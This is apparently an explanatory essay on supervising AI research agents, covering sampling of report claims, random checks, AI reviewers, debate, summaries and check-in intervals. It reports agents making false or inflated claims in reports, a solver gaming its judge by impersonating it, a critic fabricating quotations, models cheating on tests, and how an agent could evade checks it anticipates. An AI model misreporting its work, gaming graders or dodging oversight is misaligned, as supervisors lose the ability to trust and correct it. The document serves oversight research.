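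The odds of catching a false claim improve over several weeks. If the agent puts two false claims in every report and the supervisor checks five claims each Friday, the supervisor has an 88% chance of catching at least one in ten weeks. Finding one is a reason to look for more, since most of the unfaithful coding reports that Yang and colleagues found contained at least two false claims.

Some claims cover so many items that the supervisor needs to sample the items within the claim. In one of the file reviews described earlier, an agent opened 175 of 221 files and claimed to have read them all. A supervisor who picked five files at random and looked for them in the log would find at least one unopened file 69% of the time. If an agent had opened only one of 240 files and made the same claim, a single random pick would almost certainly show that the claim was false.

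A supervisor can find what a report leaves out by sampling the record rather than the report's claims. Suppose the log lists 20 runs, six of which went wrong, and the report gives the average of the other 14 without mentioning the six. If the supervisor picks five runs from the log at random and looks for each in the report, the chance of picking at least one of the missing six is 87%. This works only if the log lists every run, including the failed ones.

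### Drawing the sample after the report

The supervisor should choose which claims to check only after the agent has finished the report and can no longer edit it or the record. If the agent knows in advance which five of the 50 claims the supervisor will check, it can make sure those five are right, and the checks then reveal nothing about the other 45.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly fixed the rules of their number checker before choosing the last set of papers to test it on, so they couldn't adjust the rules to suit those papers.

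The supervisor also has to choose at random which items to check, because an agent can learn the supervisor's habits, and most people start with the headline. When an AI judge graded the papers in that collection, it looked at only about two or three questions per paper on where the numbers came from, and Opus 5.5 did fairly well on them. Yet the number checker certified only 14% of all the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 may have been careful with its main results and less careful with the rest. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis, since uncertified numbers are often correct and nobody has labelled enough of Opus 5.5's to be sure.

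A random sample can give some claims a higher chance of being checked than others. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that determine what people accept, merge or build on. One agent in their study miscounted some to-do files, which did little harm. Another said its fix was already in a set of changes, but those changes had been merged more than an hour before the fix existed. The supervisor could always check the claim that decides whether the project continues, and draw the rest of the sample at random from the other claims.

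### When the threat of a check is enough

An agent who expects that a report might be checked can write a better one, even if no check takes place. Economists have studied this effect since Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In Townsend's model, a borrower knows how much a project has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. The borrower would like to understate the earnings to repay less.

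If the lender must decide in advance exactly which reports to inspect, the best arrangement looks like ordinary debt. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Inspecting good news would waste money, because a borrower gains nothing by inventing it. A research agent, however, usually gains by claiming success, so a supervisor should inspect good news. Townsend also showed that random inspections can be cheaper than guaranteed ones.

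How often must the supervisor check? Suppose a false claim gains the agent g if nobody checks it and costs the agent L if somebody does. If the chance of a check is p, honesty pays when

p > g ÷ (g + L)

The same rule governed rewards in training, but here it applies to each claim separately. If the supervisor checks five claims out of 50, p is 10% for each, so the loss has to be more than nine times the gain.

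The supervisor needs to check a claim more often when the agent would gain more by falsifying it. Suppose the agent gains 20 from a false headline claim that goes uncaught and 1 from any of the other 49 claims, and loses 20 for each false claim that the supervisor catches. The supervisor then needs to check the headline just over half the time, but each minor claim only about one time in 20, which averages about three checks a week. Checking all 50 claims at the rate needed to deter a false headline would take more than 25 checks a week.

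The threat of a check deters only an agent that has something to lose and acts to avoid losing it. An agent without memory between projects may have nothing to lose, unless its developer uses the supervisor's findings to train it. The threat also won't deter an agent that copies a number from the wrong row by accident, because it doesn't know its claim is false. Checks can still catch those errors, but the supervisor should decide how many checks to make based on how many errors they find, not on how well they deter.

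The supervisor also has to keep checking after the agent becomes honest, even though that can seem pointless. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catching a false claim saves 100 minutes. A supervisor who decides each week whether to check will check a claim only if it has at least a 10% chance of being false. An agent that lies less often than that can lie without being checked. Townsend's model avoids this problem by assuming that both sides keep to their original arrangement. A supervisor can similarly set the number of checks in advance and make them even after a long run of good reports.

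### Claims with no answer to look up

Suppose an agent writes in its Friday report that the new method is "promising enough to justify another month". The log records what the agent ran and what it scored, and the supervisor can repeat the run to confirm the score. But two experts who accepted all of those facts might still disagree about the extra month. A supervisor who draws that sentence in a random sample therefore has nothing to check it against.

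Reports on fuzzy tasks are full of such judgements, for example that a limitation is minor, that an unexpected result isn't worth following up, or that one explanation is more natural than another. Even factual claims can be impossible to settle. Yang and colleagues set aside 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected because the records didn't show what state the work had been in.

Leaving these claims out of the sample would make checking easier, but an agent could then exaggerate in them without being caught. If a supervisor checks every number but not the descriptions of them, an agent that wants to impress has good reason to report the numbers accurately and describe them too favorably.

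The supervisor can ask the agent for the facts behind a judgement, then check them. If the agent calls a method promising because its advantage grows with model size, new runs at three sizes can show whether the advantage grows, but not whether that justifies another month of work on the method.

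## Using AI reviewers and summaries

A supervisor who can't judge an experiment, or has no time to, can have an AI reviewer do part of the job. An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks, criticises or summarises work it didn't do. FaithDetector is a reviewer that only compares claims with records. A reviewer can also look for faults in the experiment itself, such as the two hours the agent spent tuning the baseline.

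### What a reviewer needs to find, and what a supervisor needs to confirm

An AI reviewer helps if it finds faults that the supervisor would miss and the supervisor can confirm a fault once shown it. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports have a serious flaw, and that a supervisor reading alone would catch 9 of them. The reviewer objects correctly to 21 of the 30 flawed reports and wrongly to 14 of the 70 sound ones. A supervisor who can check every objection catches 21 flawed reports and rejects no sound ones. A supervisor who accepts every objection without checking catches the same 21 but also rejects 14 sound reports. A supervisor who can't check the objections and doesn't trust the reviewer still catches only 9.

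The reviewer also needs access to the work, because if it sees only the Friday page, it can't find the tuning hours either. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, says that judging an agent often requires looking things up or rerunning code, because the text of the agent's answer isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded.

### Anthropic's experiment of 2022

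Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to study this problem before such systems existed. They chose questions on which an AI assistant knew more than the participants but less than experts, so that they could use known answers to check who was right.

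Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the assistant's help and a different 100 without it. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it.

| | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, prompted in the best way tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
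| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants beat the assistant partly by asking it for statements they could check. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the text for it. The exam questions had no text to search, so some participants asked about each option in a new conversation and looked for contradictions.

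Even when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 88% of the story questions and 81% of the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the people knew too little to challenge them. The experiment was easier than real supervision, since participants learned the right answer after each question. The figures for each task come from only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who, working alone, did better than the assistant.

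### One disputed claim, step by step

Suppose an agent claims in its Friday report that its new method beats the baseline by two points. In a critique, the reviewer receives the report, the log and the files, and looks for the best reason to doubt the claim. It writes that the agent tuned the new method for 40 hours and the baseline for two, and cites the log entries. The supervisor adds up the hours in those entries.

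The supervisor now knows that the objection is accurate but may not know whether it matters. In a debate, the agent might reply that the baseline needed little tuning because it started from its inventors' published settings. The reviewer might answer that those settings were for a much larger dataset, and point to a graph on which the baseline was still improving when the agent stopped. The supervisor can read that graph without knowing much about training. If doubts remain, the supervisor can order another 38 hours of tuning for the baseline and see whether the gap closes.

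In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. Two equally capable systems compete for a judge's verdict, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Critique relies on a related assumption, that pointing out a flaw takes less effort than finding it. The reviewer may have to read thousands of log entries to notice the unequal tuning, but the supervisor needs to read only a few.

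Some flaws can't be traced to a few entries. An agent might defend its conclusion with forty plausible steps, one of them wrong, and the reviewer might recognize that the conclusion is false without finding the wrong step. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. An objection that the project isn't "worth another month" is also hard to confirm.

### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people judging claims outside their expertise. The study had 507 participants in five conditions. In the main condition, each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each assigned one statement, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

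Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned statement and participants could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made a similar comparison on 121 claims about COVID-19 and, as its title indicates, also favoured debate.

With roughly a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started unusually low, so part of its gain could be a drift back towards 50%. Two other results are more useful to a supervisor. The accuracy of majority votes among participants rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, whereas discussing the debate in groups added nothing. Participants who judged a debate alone or in groups were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85%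 confident.

### Debate with AI judges

A supervisor might want an AI judge to read the debate too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In one of the two conditions compared, a critic (a second copy of the strong model) also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

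The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1, the score used earlier for FaithDetector, changed when the critic was added. The last two columns show how often judges that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Strong model and judge | Change with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
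| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programs) | +1.4 points, possibly chance | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programs) | −0.2 points, possibly chance | 67% | 53% |

In the top three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. These two differences occurred together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

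A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate. Letting both sides reply changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairings where the critic helped, and did not make the judge measurably more accurate. A supervisor with limited time may therefore do nearly as well reading one good objection as reading a full debate.

Carro and colleagues also got mixed results with AI judges. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the text under discussion. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the benefit came from debaters supplying evidence. Debate would then suit a supervisor who has no time to open the log, if the debaters quote it accurately.

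### What happens when a reviewer is trained to win

An agent trained on a grader's scores learns to satisfy the grader. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker, fixed model judged whether each answer was correct. If the solver earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. The researchers had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

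Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

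The critic also learned to mislead. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions but was rewarded more when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely confirmed that a solution was right. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Against a weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge by default unless something restrains it. They imposed a limit of up to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

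A reviewer rewarded for persuading people that work is flawed can overclaim just as an agent can, so its objections need checking too. The study covered only mathematics, where a judge can often work out the answer. False objections may be harder to dismiss on fuzzy tasks.

### Replacing the record with a summary

An AI reviewer can also condense a week's log into a summary that a supervisor has time to read. It is hard to measure whether the summary has kept what matters, because nobody knows exactly what a perfect summary of a research project would contain. In 2026, researchers avoided this problem by using invented languages whose rules they knew.

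In one experiment, researchers created 48 languages with grammar based on real ones. Each had common rules, such as word order, and rarer exceptions, such as a prefix used only when the object of a sentence was an animal. A strong model studied 100 phrases with English translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar, within a fixed length limit. A weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, then used the summary to translate 40 new phrases or to judge whether a proposed translation was right. All the models had the same vocabulary list, so the summary only had to convey the grammar.

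| What Gemma received besides the vocabulary | New phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| 100 worked examples | 40% |
| The best summary, by Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Both | 50% |

The summary, limited to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words), helped about as much as all 100 examples, since the difference between 40% and 43% is within the margin of error. Adding the summary to the examples improved Gemma's translations in 39 of the 48 languages, which suggests that a supervisor with access to the record might still want a summary.

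The best summary was better than the 100 examples for checking translations. Gemma judged up to 77% of proposed translations correctly, where each wrong one broke a single grammar rule. No summary helped Qwen2.5-7B, an even weaker model, translate better, but its accuracy at checking rose from 51%, which is close to guessing, to 64%. Similarly, a supervisor who could never have run the experiment might still be able to check it with a good summary.

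The best summary length depended on the task. Gemma translated worse when Opus's summaries exceeded 150 tokens, but longer summaries did not harm its checking. Opus's 150-token summary also helped more than the complete rulebook from which the researchers had built the languages. For translation, the researchers attributed this to the wording, because the summary still helped more when they cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had included.

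Skill at the task did not guarantee a useful summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of phrases correctly when it had the examples, compared with 99% for Opus, but its best summary was only about as useful as 15 worked examples. For one language in which the verb came last, Sonnet's summary incorrectly placed it second. An agent may therefore do good research but summarize it too poorly for its supervisor to judge the work.

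The two models also handled bad data differently. When the researchers scrambled the word order in half the examples, Opus often stopped stating a fixed order, while Sonnet kept giving one. For the language where the verb came last, Sonnet repeated its earlier mistake and added "but flexible".

Opus was better at correcting a reader's false beliefs than at leaving out what the reader already knew. When the researchers told it that the weak model had a false belief about a rule, it corrected the belief in 44 of 48 summaries, but when they told it that the weak model already knew a rule, it left the rule out of only 2 summaries.

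The researchers describe this as a toy setting whose results may not carry over to research. They tested only cooperative summarisers, and say that summaries don't help if the summariser is working against the reader. They also warn that a summary may contain errors or omit a rare but important finding. A supervisor could run a similar test by reading a reviewer's summaries of finished projects, answering questions about what those projects found, and then looking up the correct answers.

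### Two judges and thirty papers

A verdict can depend heavily on which reviewer gives it. GPT-6 Astra was the official judge of the 135 agent-written papers discussed earlier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them for honesty, with the same instructions and criteria but different software around the model.

| | Opus 5.5 passed the paper | Opus 5.5 failed the paper |
|---|---|---|
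| **GPT-6 Astra passed the paper** | 5 | 1 |
| **GPT-6 Astra failed the paper** | 7 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. Chance variation between gradings explains little of this difference, because each judge gave the same verdict on at least 93% of criteria when it graded a paper again. A supervisor who asked the same judge four times would get similar answers and could mistake them for confirmation.

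The judges agreed more about which agents were better. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues grouped the agents by developer, both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in those by agents built on openly available models. A supervisor could therefore trust a comparison between agents more than a pass rate. Nobody has worked out which judge was right where they differed, so the extra passes could mean that one judge was too lenient or that the other was too strict.

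### Who checks the reviewer?

If a supervisor can't trust the agent's report, it isn't obvious why they should trust an AI reviewer's. Adding another AI system to check the reviewer leaves the same problem, because somebody must then check that system.

The supervisor doesn't have to trust a reviewer's objection, because anyone who opens the file can see whether the reviewer invented a quotation. But when a reviewer finds nothing wrong, there is no specific claim to check. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of AI judges' criticisms of agents' work, illustrates this difference. Human graders marked each criticism with labels such as "spot on" or "should not have flagged", but the collection doesn't focus on errors the judges missed.

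A supervisor, or a specialist working for one, could measure those misses by planting faults, as has been done with reviewers for medical journals. They could plant one fault in each of 50 sound projects, undertuning the baseline in some and copying test examples into the training data in others, and count how many the AI reviewer finds. If it finds 40, its true detection rate for such faults is probably between 67% and 89%. Giving it other sound projects with no planted faults would show how often it raises false alarms. Because the person running the test knows where the planted faults are, they don't need another reviewer to check this one, and a single test can inform the reading of hundreds of later reports.

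Suppose that 30% of reports are flawed, and that an AI reviewer catches 80% of the flawed reports and wrongly objects to 10% of the sound ones. When it raises no objection, the chance that a report is flawed falls from 30% to about 9%. But if the 80% was measured on planted faults, and the reviewer catches only 40% of the flaws that agents really produce, the chance falls only to about 22%. How well planted faults solve the problem of checking the reviewer therefore depends on how closely they resemble real ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, and on fuzzy tasks experts may not even agree that a planted fault is a fault.

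Elasky and colleagues recommend a related test before anyone relies on a critic. The test measures whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. When the judge is a human supervisor, that means testing the supervisor as well.

### When the reviewer was trained like the agent

Real faults, unlike planted ones, have already got past the agent. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model, it may miss them for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of planted faults, but half of the agent's real faults come from a misconception that both copies share. The reviewer then misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest, so it catches only 40% of the real faults.

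Some evidence supports using a different model as the reviewer. *ACT as Human* (2025), which used AI systems to label data, got better results when one model criticised another's labels than when a model criticised its own. The paper suggests that models may favour their own outputs. In the regraded papers, Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every developer's agents, and the difference was largest for agents from Anthropic, its own developer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that chance could explain that pattern. They also cite research in which a reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence, so replacing a strong reviewer with a weak one from another company could make the reviews worse.

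Putting several copies of one model on a panel doesn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss debates they had read. After discussion, the accuracy of panels of only Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. The accuracy of panels drawn from five models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones in the single-model panels, but gave up incorrect answers more often in the mixed panels. The two kinds of panel also differed in the personas that the researchers assigned to the judges, so the variety of models may not explain the whole difference.

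Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes when reviewing. A supervisor can make reviewers more independent by withholding the agent's explanation at first and collecting each reviewer's verdict before showing it the others'. In the 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents that reviewed their own drafts had neither safeguard, since they chose which reviews to believe.

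## How long to leave between check-ins

An error that the supervisor finds on Friday may have spoiled everything the agent has done since Monday. Checking every hour would limit the damage but leave the supervisor little time for anything else. The best interval depends on how often the agent makes errors, how long a review takes and how likely a review is to catch them.

### A simple model

As an illustration, suppose an agent makes errors at random, averaging r per hour, and all its work after an error is wasted until the supervisor catches the error. The supervisor reviews the work every T hours. Each review takes c hours and catches an existing error with probability p.

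Reviews cost c/T hours for every hour of work. An error arises, on average, halfway between two reviews, so it wastes T/2 hours before the supervisor has any chance to catch it. Catching it takes 1/p reviews on average, and each of the 1/p − 1 reviews that miss it lets it run for another T hours. One error therefore wastes T/2 + T(1/p − 1) hours, or T(1/p − 1/2), and the total cost per hour of work is

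cost = c/T + rT(1/p − 1/2)

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

T = √(c ÷ (r(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose the agent makes one error every 40 hours and a review takes half an hour.

| Chance that a review catches an error | Best interval | Total cost, as a share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.3 hours | 16% |
| 50% | 3.7 hours | 27% |
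| 25% | 2.4 hours | 42% |
| 10% | 1.5 hours | 69% |

The 25% row isn't too pessimistic, because the journal reviewers described earlier found only about a quarter to a third of the major errors planted in manuscripts.

As p falls, the formula gives ever shorter intervals between reviews, but the combined loss from errors and reviews still rises. When p is zero, the reader detects no errors, so the errors continue however frequent the reviews are, and each review wastes half an hour.

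Reviewing less often but more thoroughly can be better. If an hour-long review would catch half the errors instead of a quarter, the supervisor could review every 5.2 hours instead of every 2.4, and the total loss would fall from 42% to 39%.

When p is 1, the formula becomes √(2c/r), which engineers have used for decades to decide how often a long computer job should save its state. After a crash, the job can restart from the last save instead of the beginning. Each save takes time, but longer gaps between saves mean more work to repeat. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) showed that the best interval is roughly the square root of 2 × the saving time × the average time between failures. At one installation, saving took 15 seconds and failures came every 14.7 hours on average, which gave an interval of about 21 minutes.

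Young assumed that the operator learns of a failure almost as soon as it happens. But an agent that has barely tuned the baseline keeps running and sending reports, which is why the supervisor's version needs p. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) studied computer errors that are discovered only after a delay, and found that Young's formula still holds approximately if the operator can trace when the error began. In that study, the delay doesn't depend on how often the computer saves. A supervisor, however, may learn of an error only by reviewing the work, so the interval between check-ins determines much of the delay.

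### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an error missed at one review has the same chance of being caught at the next. Suppose instead that a quarter of errors are obvious and the supervisor would never notice the rest. A review still catches a new error 25% of the time, but frequent reviews now help only with the obvious errors, which arise once every 160 hours. The best interval rises from 2.4 hours to 12.6. A supervisor who doesn't know that unequal tuning matters is closer to this second case, and would gain more from one review by a specialist than from any number of their own.

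Reviews also take longer when there is more work to read, so waiting saves only the time spent on what every review repeats, such as remembering where the project stood. A supervisor who gives every review the same half hour will miss more when there is more to read. Both points favour shorter intervals, but a supervisor who checks in two hours into a ten-hour training run may find nothing to judge.

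In the model, an hour of the supervisor's time also counts the same as an hour of the agent's, and there is only one agent. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, half-hour reviews after every 6.3 hours of agent work would take about a quarter of each person's day, and reviews after every 2.4 hours would take about two-thirds.

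Some errors do far more harm than wasting time. If an agent might delete the only copy of a dataset, the supervisor should require approval before the deletion, whatever the reporting interval. Errors may also come in clusters. Young observed that computer failures do, because people often think they have fixed a cause when they haven't. A supervisor who has just corrected an agent therefore has good reason to check again soon.

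The supervisor can use rough estimates of these quantities, because doubling or halving the best interval raises the total loss by only a quarter, for example from 16% to 20%. A much larger problem is the model's assumption that an error is fixed once somebody has caught it.

### Six days on an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the study discussed earlier, in which agents reviewed their own drafts and cited the most lenient verdict. The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the result.

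Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute posed one question, whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because new data differ from the old.

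Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for computing, and full access to the web. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point. The agents originally had five days, but the researchers gave them a sixth day when they finished with drafts that their own reviewers rated "Weak Reject".

The authors rejected both papers. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the personality paper's originality. The detector agent had tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

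Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better, and Nguyen praised the detector paper for being open about its limitations. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agents, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. The main problem was poor judgement about what to investigate.

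The damaging decisions came early. The personality agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and evaluate three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. The detector agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been asked for was impossible, and spent most of the remaining time supporting that claim. Both agents fixed small problems and reran experiments, but neither started over.

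Their AI reviewers noticed much of what was wrong. One objected that the failure of "six hand-designed statistics" did not establish the detector paper's negative conclusion, and Nguyen's main criticism was the same. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the model, p should therefore be the chance that a review both catches an error and gets it fixed. That chance was close to zero for the most serious errors in these projects, so ten rounds of review achieved little.

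Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

The researchers also gave the detector question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software. It made most of the same mistakes, though it found a real dataset to work with, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to data. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for testing the best one or writing the paper.

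### What an earlier check-in might have caught

Nobody redirected the agents' research while they worked, so the experiment can't show whether earlier check-ins would have helped. The suggestions in the last column below are inferences from the timelines.

| What went wrong | When a supervisor could have seen it | What a check-in might have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The personality agent settled on one method and ignored the others | After 5 hours | A proper trial of the others, with 115 hours left |
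| The detector agent rejected six approaches on weak evidence | After 14 hours | A stronger test on real data, with over 100 hours left |
| GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly all its money on trying out ideas | During the first two days | Money set aside for the main experiment |
| The Opus agents were leaving more than half their model credit unspent | On any later day | Further experiments |
| The agents had no good new ideas once the early ones failed | After the first day | Little, unless the supervisor supplied an idea |

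A supervisor who received reports only on Fridays could have missed the entire six-day project. A check-in at the end of the first day would have left time to correct both of the early decisions. Requiring a check-in whenever an agent wants to abandon an approach, instead of at a fixed time, might work even better. Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar. Their agents could not start writing for 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still explored too little, though a human might have been stricter than the subagent.

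Check-ins might not have saved the papers. The agents forgot or ignored instructions about exploration time and page limits, so they might have done the same with a supervisor's corrections. A supervisor would also have needed enough expertise to see that the early tests were too weak. The sixth day didn't save either paper, though the agents got no new direction with the extra time. The personality agent spent nine hours of that day testing a new method, which failed.

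A supervisor also has to know what to look for. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve. A supervisor who designed check-ins around that prediction would have concentrated on the engineering, which went well.

These are only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They say in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this could have influenced the study, and that they would like people who disagree with them to join future ones.

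### How long agents work unaided

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed on half its attempts.

The longest horizons are now too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours if it counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discards them and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The lowest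 is the most relevant to a supervisor who wants the task done properly, because it doesn't give the model credit for cheating.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, was METR's next update. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Agents did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When the agents designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

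In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But when OpenAI measured agents on its own researchers' tasks, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

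TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Completed tasks may still need checking, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

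OpenAI's agents therefore fell short of a 50% success rate on tasks much shorter than the horizons METR reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that agents do worse on messier ones. Messiness may not explain the whole gap, though, because OpenAI's and METR's results involve different models and definitions of success.

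### Why a 50% horizon is not a safe interval

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can act alone. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can safely work for 16 hours between reports. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and if an agent is four times as fast, it has time in those 16 hours for work that would take a person 64 hours.

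Even if the agent worked at human speed, a 50% chance of failure would be far too high for most purposes. The agent in the worked example makes one error every 40 hours, so it has a 50% chance of working for about 28 hours without one. But the best interval between reviews was 6.3 hours for a supervisor who catches every error and 2.4 hours for one who catches a quarter of them. If the second supervisor waited 28 hours between reviews, the average error would last 98 hours before the supervisor caught it.

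In a January note for METR (2026), a main contributor to the time horizon research warns that some tasks, including those where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify, aren't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The agent in the note's example can work for only 48 minutes before its chance of having made an error exceeds 2%. That figure assumes a constant error rate, which real agents may not have. METR's tests also include too few tasks to measure horizons for very high success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length.

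METR also knows when an agent has failed, because its tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. A supervisor reading a report about a task without such criteria may not find out about a failure at the next check-in, or at all.

A 50% success rate is an average over tasks that can have very different success rates. Of the tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who learns which tasks an agent usually gets right can leave longer gaps between check-ins on those. In OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. The same agent may therefore need much closer supervision when it moves from monitoring training runs to writing that software.

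## Deciding from many reports at once

A company deciding whether to release an AI system might have ten reports, each from an agent that looked for dangerous behaviour in a different way. Ten reports are much better evidence than one if the agents' mistakes are independent. If a single mistake could have affected all ten, the company can end up confident and wrong, even when every agent has reported its findings faithfully and its uncertainty fairly.

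### Ten reports with one flaw

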